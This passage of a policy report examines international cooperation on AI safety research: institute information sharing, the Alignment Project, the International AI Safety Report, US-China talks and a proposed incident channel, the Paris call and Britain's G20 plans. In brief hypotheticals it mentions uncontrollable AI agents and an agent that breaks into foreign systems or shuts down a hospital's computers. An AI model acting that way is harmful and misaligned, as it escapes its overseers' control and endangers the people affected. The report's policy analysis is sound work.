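Even members that agree on a method can't share everything they learn with it. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, sorted the information held by the British and American institutes by asking two questions. Could it contain a company's secrets? If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security? Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, reaches roughly these answers:

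| Share with the whole network by default | Decide case by case | Don't share with the network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Test standards and software | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Risk management standards | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Test results after release | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |
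| Lessons on running an institute | Forecasts of capabilities and risks | Model parameters and proprietary data |

The institutes are cautious partly because companies give them access voluntarily. If a company's secrets leaked through a foreign partner, the company could stop cooperating, and the institute would lose much of what makes it useful to the network. An institute with legal power to demand information could take more risks.

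Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of leaking a shared result in a given year. The chance of a leak is 2% if the British institute tells one ally and about 17% if it tells all nine other members. If a leak would cost the institute company access worth £50 million, each additional partner adds an expected cost of around £1 million. Sharing is worth that cost if the partner sends back findings worth £3 million, but not if it has little to send.

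The most sensitive exchanges happen between pairs of states. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and published results afterwards. A network of ten can't easily copy that arrangement, and its smaller members have little bargaining power to demand it.

Caution also reduces the benefit of joining the coalition. The institutes could publish most of what they can safely share with all ten members, so a country gains little privileged information by joining. It does get a say in the guidance and contact with experienced staff. Thurnherr argues that the sharing institutes also benefit, because partners with better tools can contribute more and companies face fewer conflicting demands.

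Thurnherr's ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the categories are broad. Test results, for example, range from a maths score to instructions that get a model to help with an attack. The Canadian institute has proposed a finer distinction, which UK AISI summarised. Evaluators would be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method and withhold only dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Thurnherr also warns against eliminating all duplication, because institutes that rely on the same method may all miss the same flaw.

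### A fund and a scientific review

The Alignment Project is the clearest case of a coalition that includes governments and pays for new safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its supporters include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several charities, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached about £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase.

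The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of up to £1 million and the possibility of free computing power. Even if these projects had received the fund's entire £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000, enough for a small team but not for a large laboratory. The fund's total is between 2% and 3% of what CERN's members owe in a year.

The projects cover ways to align AI systems and to control those that aren't aligned, and draw on fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Rivals usually find such work harder to share than test standards, but these companies are paying outside researchers to do it, so none has to reveal its own techniques. Most of the work is also too general for any one company to expect to keep the benefits to itself.

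The fund is stable mainly because its members have few obligations after they have paid. If one company stops contributing, the others can still fund projects, and grants already paid remain useful. The fund is weakest at renewal, because research that outlasts a grant depends on another round, and each supporter may prefer to let the others pay for it. It's also hard to know how much the fund increases spending on outside safety research, because a company might have spent its share that way anyway.

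Governments have a separate arrangement for reviewing existing research. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers evidence on what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how well safeguards work. It doesn't fund new experiments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the British government provides its staff. About 100 experts worked on each of the two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, with the backing of around 30 countries and international bodies.

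The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. China backed both. American scientists still worked on the second edition and American officials can still read it, so the United States lost almost nothing by not endorsing it. The remaining backers continued without it, as most coalitions in this field have done after losing a member. The US decision mainly weakened the report's authority, because a minister in another country can now point out that the leading AI power doesn't endorse it.

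### The United States and China

The two countries that lead the development of AI have discussed its risks at the highest level, but there is no public sign of a joint research programme.

In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. They filled in some details at the White House in September. China's foreign ministry announced regular talks on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another round in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

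Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested two topics for the talks in September: how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups. Failure on either would harm both the United States and China, so each has a reason to cooperate even without trusting the other.

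By 10 November, Bessent was describing something a little closer to shared research. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Bucknall and colleagues count protocols and best practices among the safest things for rivals to share. But the exchange was still only expected, and sharing existing methods is a more limited form of cooperation than developing new ones together.

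Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. Public accounts don't make clear whether officials also held a separate working session of the dialogue that month.

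The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country.

A government might use such a channel even if it cared only about itself. Suppose an American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers, and there is a 5% chance that China takes this for an attack and responds in a way that costs the United States $50 billion. If a prompt warning cuts the chance to 1%, it is worth $2 billion to the United States, which would send it even if the embarrassment and lost secrets cost $500 million. At that cost, the United States would keep quiet about a smaller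 accident with only a 0.5% chance of the same escalation, because a warning could save at most $250 million.

On these figures, the channel needs no penalties, but states would use it to report only the most serious incidents. Researchers also need reports of small incidents, which are more common and often show a problem before it causes serious harm. Warnings also have to be believable. A country could claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, so technical staff on the other side would need enough evidence to tell the difference, and supplying that evidence might reveal how the model works.

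The wider dispute over technology could interrupt these efforts. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and related technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that keeping the chip dispute in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for talks on AI, TAG24 reported. Linking the two would give each side more to offer, but a dispute over chips could then close the emergency channel.

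### Agreement among researchers

Researchers from the United States and China have agreed on some research priorities. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Participants came from American developers, Chinese universities and several governments' safety institutes, among other organizations. Two months before the meeting, the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed.

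The Singapore Consensus divides research into three areas:

- assessing risks, for example by measuring dangerous capabilities
- building systems that behave as intended
- controlling systems after deployment, for example by monitoring them and being able to shut them down.

Rivals can gain from sharing work that gives neither much advantage, as aircraft makers do when they share information about accidents.

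The researchers could agree on a list of priorities partly because nobody had to give up a favourite topic, as some would have to when setting a budget. The participants had also chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety, so the agreement doesn't show that researchers in general share their views. And they didn't speak for their governments or employers, which control the money and access to models.

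An agreed list can still make a later coalition easier to form. If the United States and China decided to fund safety research together, their officials wouldn't have to start by asking what that research might include. Until then, separate national programmes can use the list to avoid repeating one another's work, even without an agreement to cooperate.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together to sign a declaration on AI safety, known as the Paris call. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not joined an earlier call for human control of advanced AI, which leaders from over twenty countries made on 21 September.

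The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The list was changing as governments published it. Canada's copy, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations.

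The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that Bessent took part in the meeting, so the American government was willing to discuss the subject without endorsing the result. For some of the promises, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than the American government's would, because the companies have the models. But the call can't cover the whole frontier without Google, Meta and the Chinese developers.

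Its promises differ a good deal in how much they ask and how easily anyone could check them:

| Promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Build a common framework for testing models and managing risks | Whether the signatories publish one |
| Publish test findings that aren't sensitive, in a standard format, and put them in a shared public collection | Whether the collection exists and who adds to it |
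| Support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate" | Very little, since developers can say it isn't appropriate |
| Have ways to shut down models, including during training | Only an auditor with access could tell |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | Little, unless the reports become public |
| Give whistleblowers safe channels | Whether governments create them |

The shared collection would come closest to joint research. It could hold test tools, risk assessments and results. The signatories recognise a possible role for the institute network in making methods and results comparable. Because the collection would be a public good, Google could use it without signing, and the signatories have not said who will pay for it. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

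Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the call's contents but told Global News that it would never work without follow-up from regulators (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

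Their criticism is strongest for promises that put a company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release to let outsiders test a model. It is weaker for a common format for test results, which developers might use without being forced to once enough others do. Somebody would still have to design the format and maintain the collection of results.

### Britain's plan for the G20

The United Kingdom chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to put AI near the top of its agenda. On 4 December 2026, The National reported that the British government hoped to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Prime Minister Andy Burnham was due to present his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later that month. Libnanews reports that he has offered the expertise of the British institute and wants to advance international standards.

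A coalition of willing states would not have to persuade every G20 member. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI in a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the British insisted on unanimity, they could expect either no agreement or a very weak one. A smaller group could ask more of its members, but it would have less influence over the countries that produce most frontier models. Middle powers can usefully share tests and incident reports without those countries, but they can't regulate the training of a model in California or Hangzhou.

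The plan would also make more work depend on one government. The United Kingdom already coordinates the institute network, leads the Alignment Project and staffs the International AI Safety Report. It has good reasons to do so, since it has a capable institute and few large developers of its own to protect. But a budget cut or policy change in London could weaken all three at once, much as the closure of the Halden reactor left its partners looking for other test sites. National shares like CERN's or fixed percentages like ITER's would spread that risk, but neither the network nor the Alignment Project appears to have such a rule.

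The British proposal is about regulation, so it could succeed without producing any research. A research commitment would not have to be expensive. If each of the institute network's ten members paid £2 million a year into a common programme, the programme would receive £20 million a year, nearly three quarters of what the Alignment Project had raised in total by February 2026. If the United States declined, the other nine would still contribute £18 million a year.
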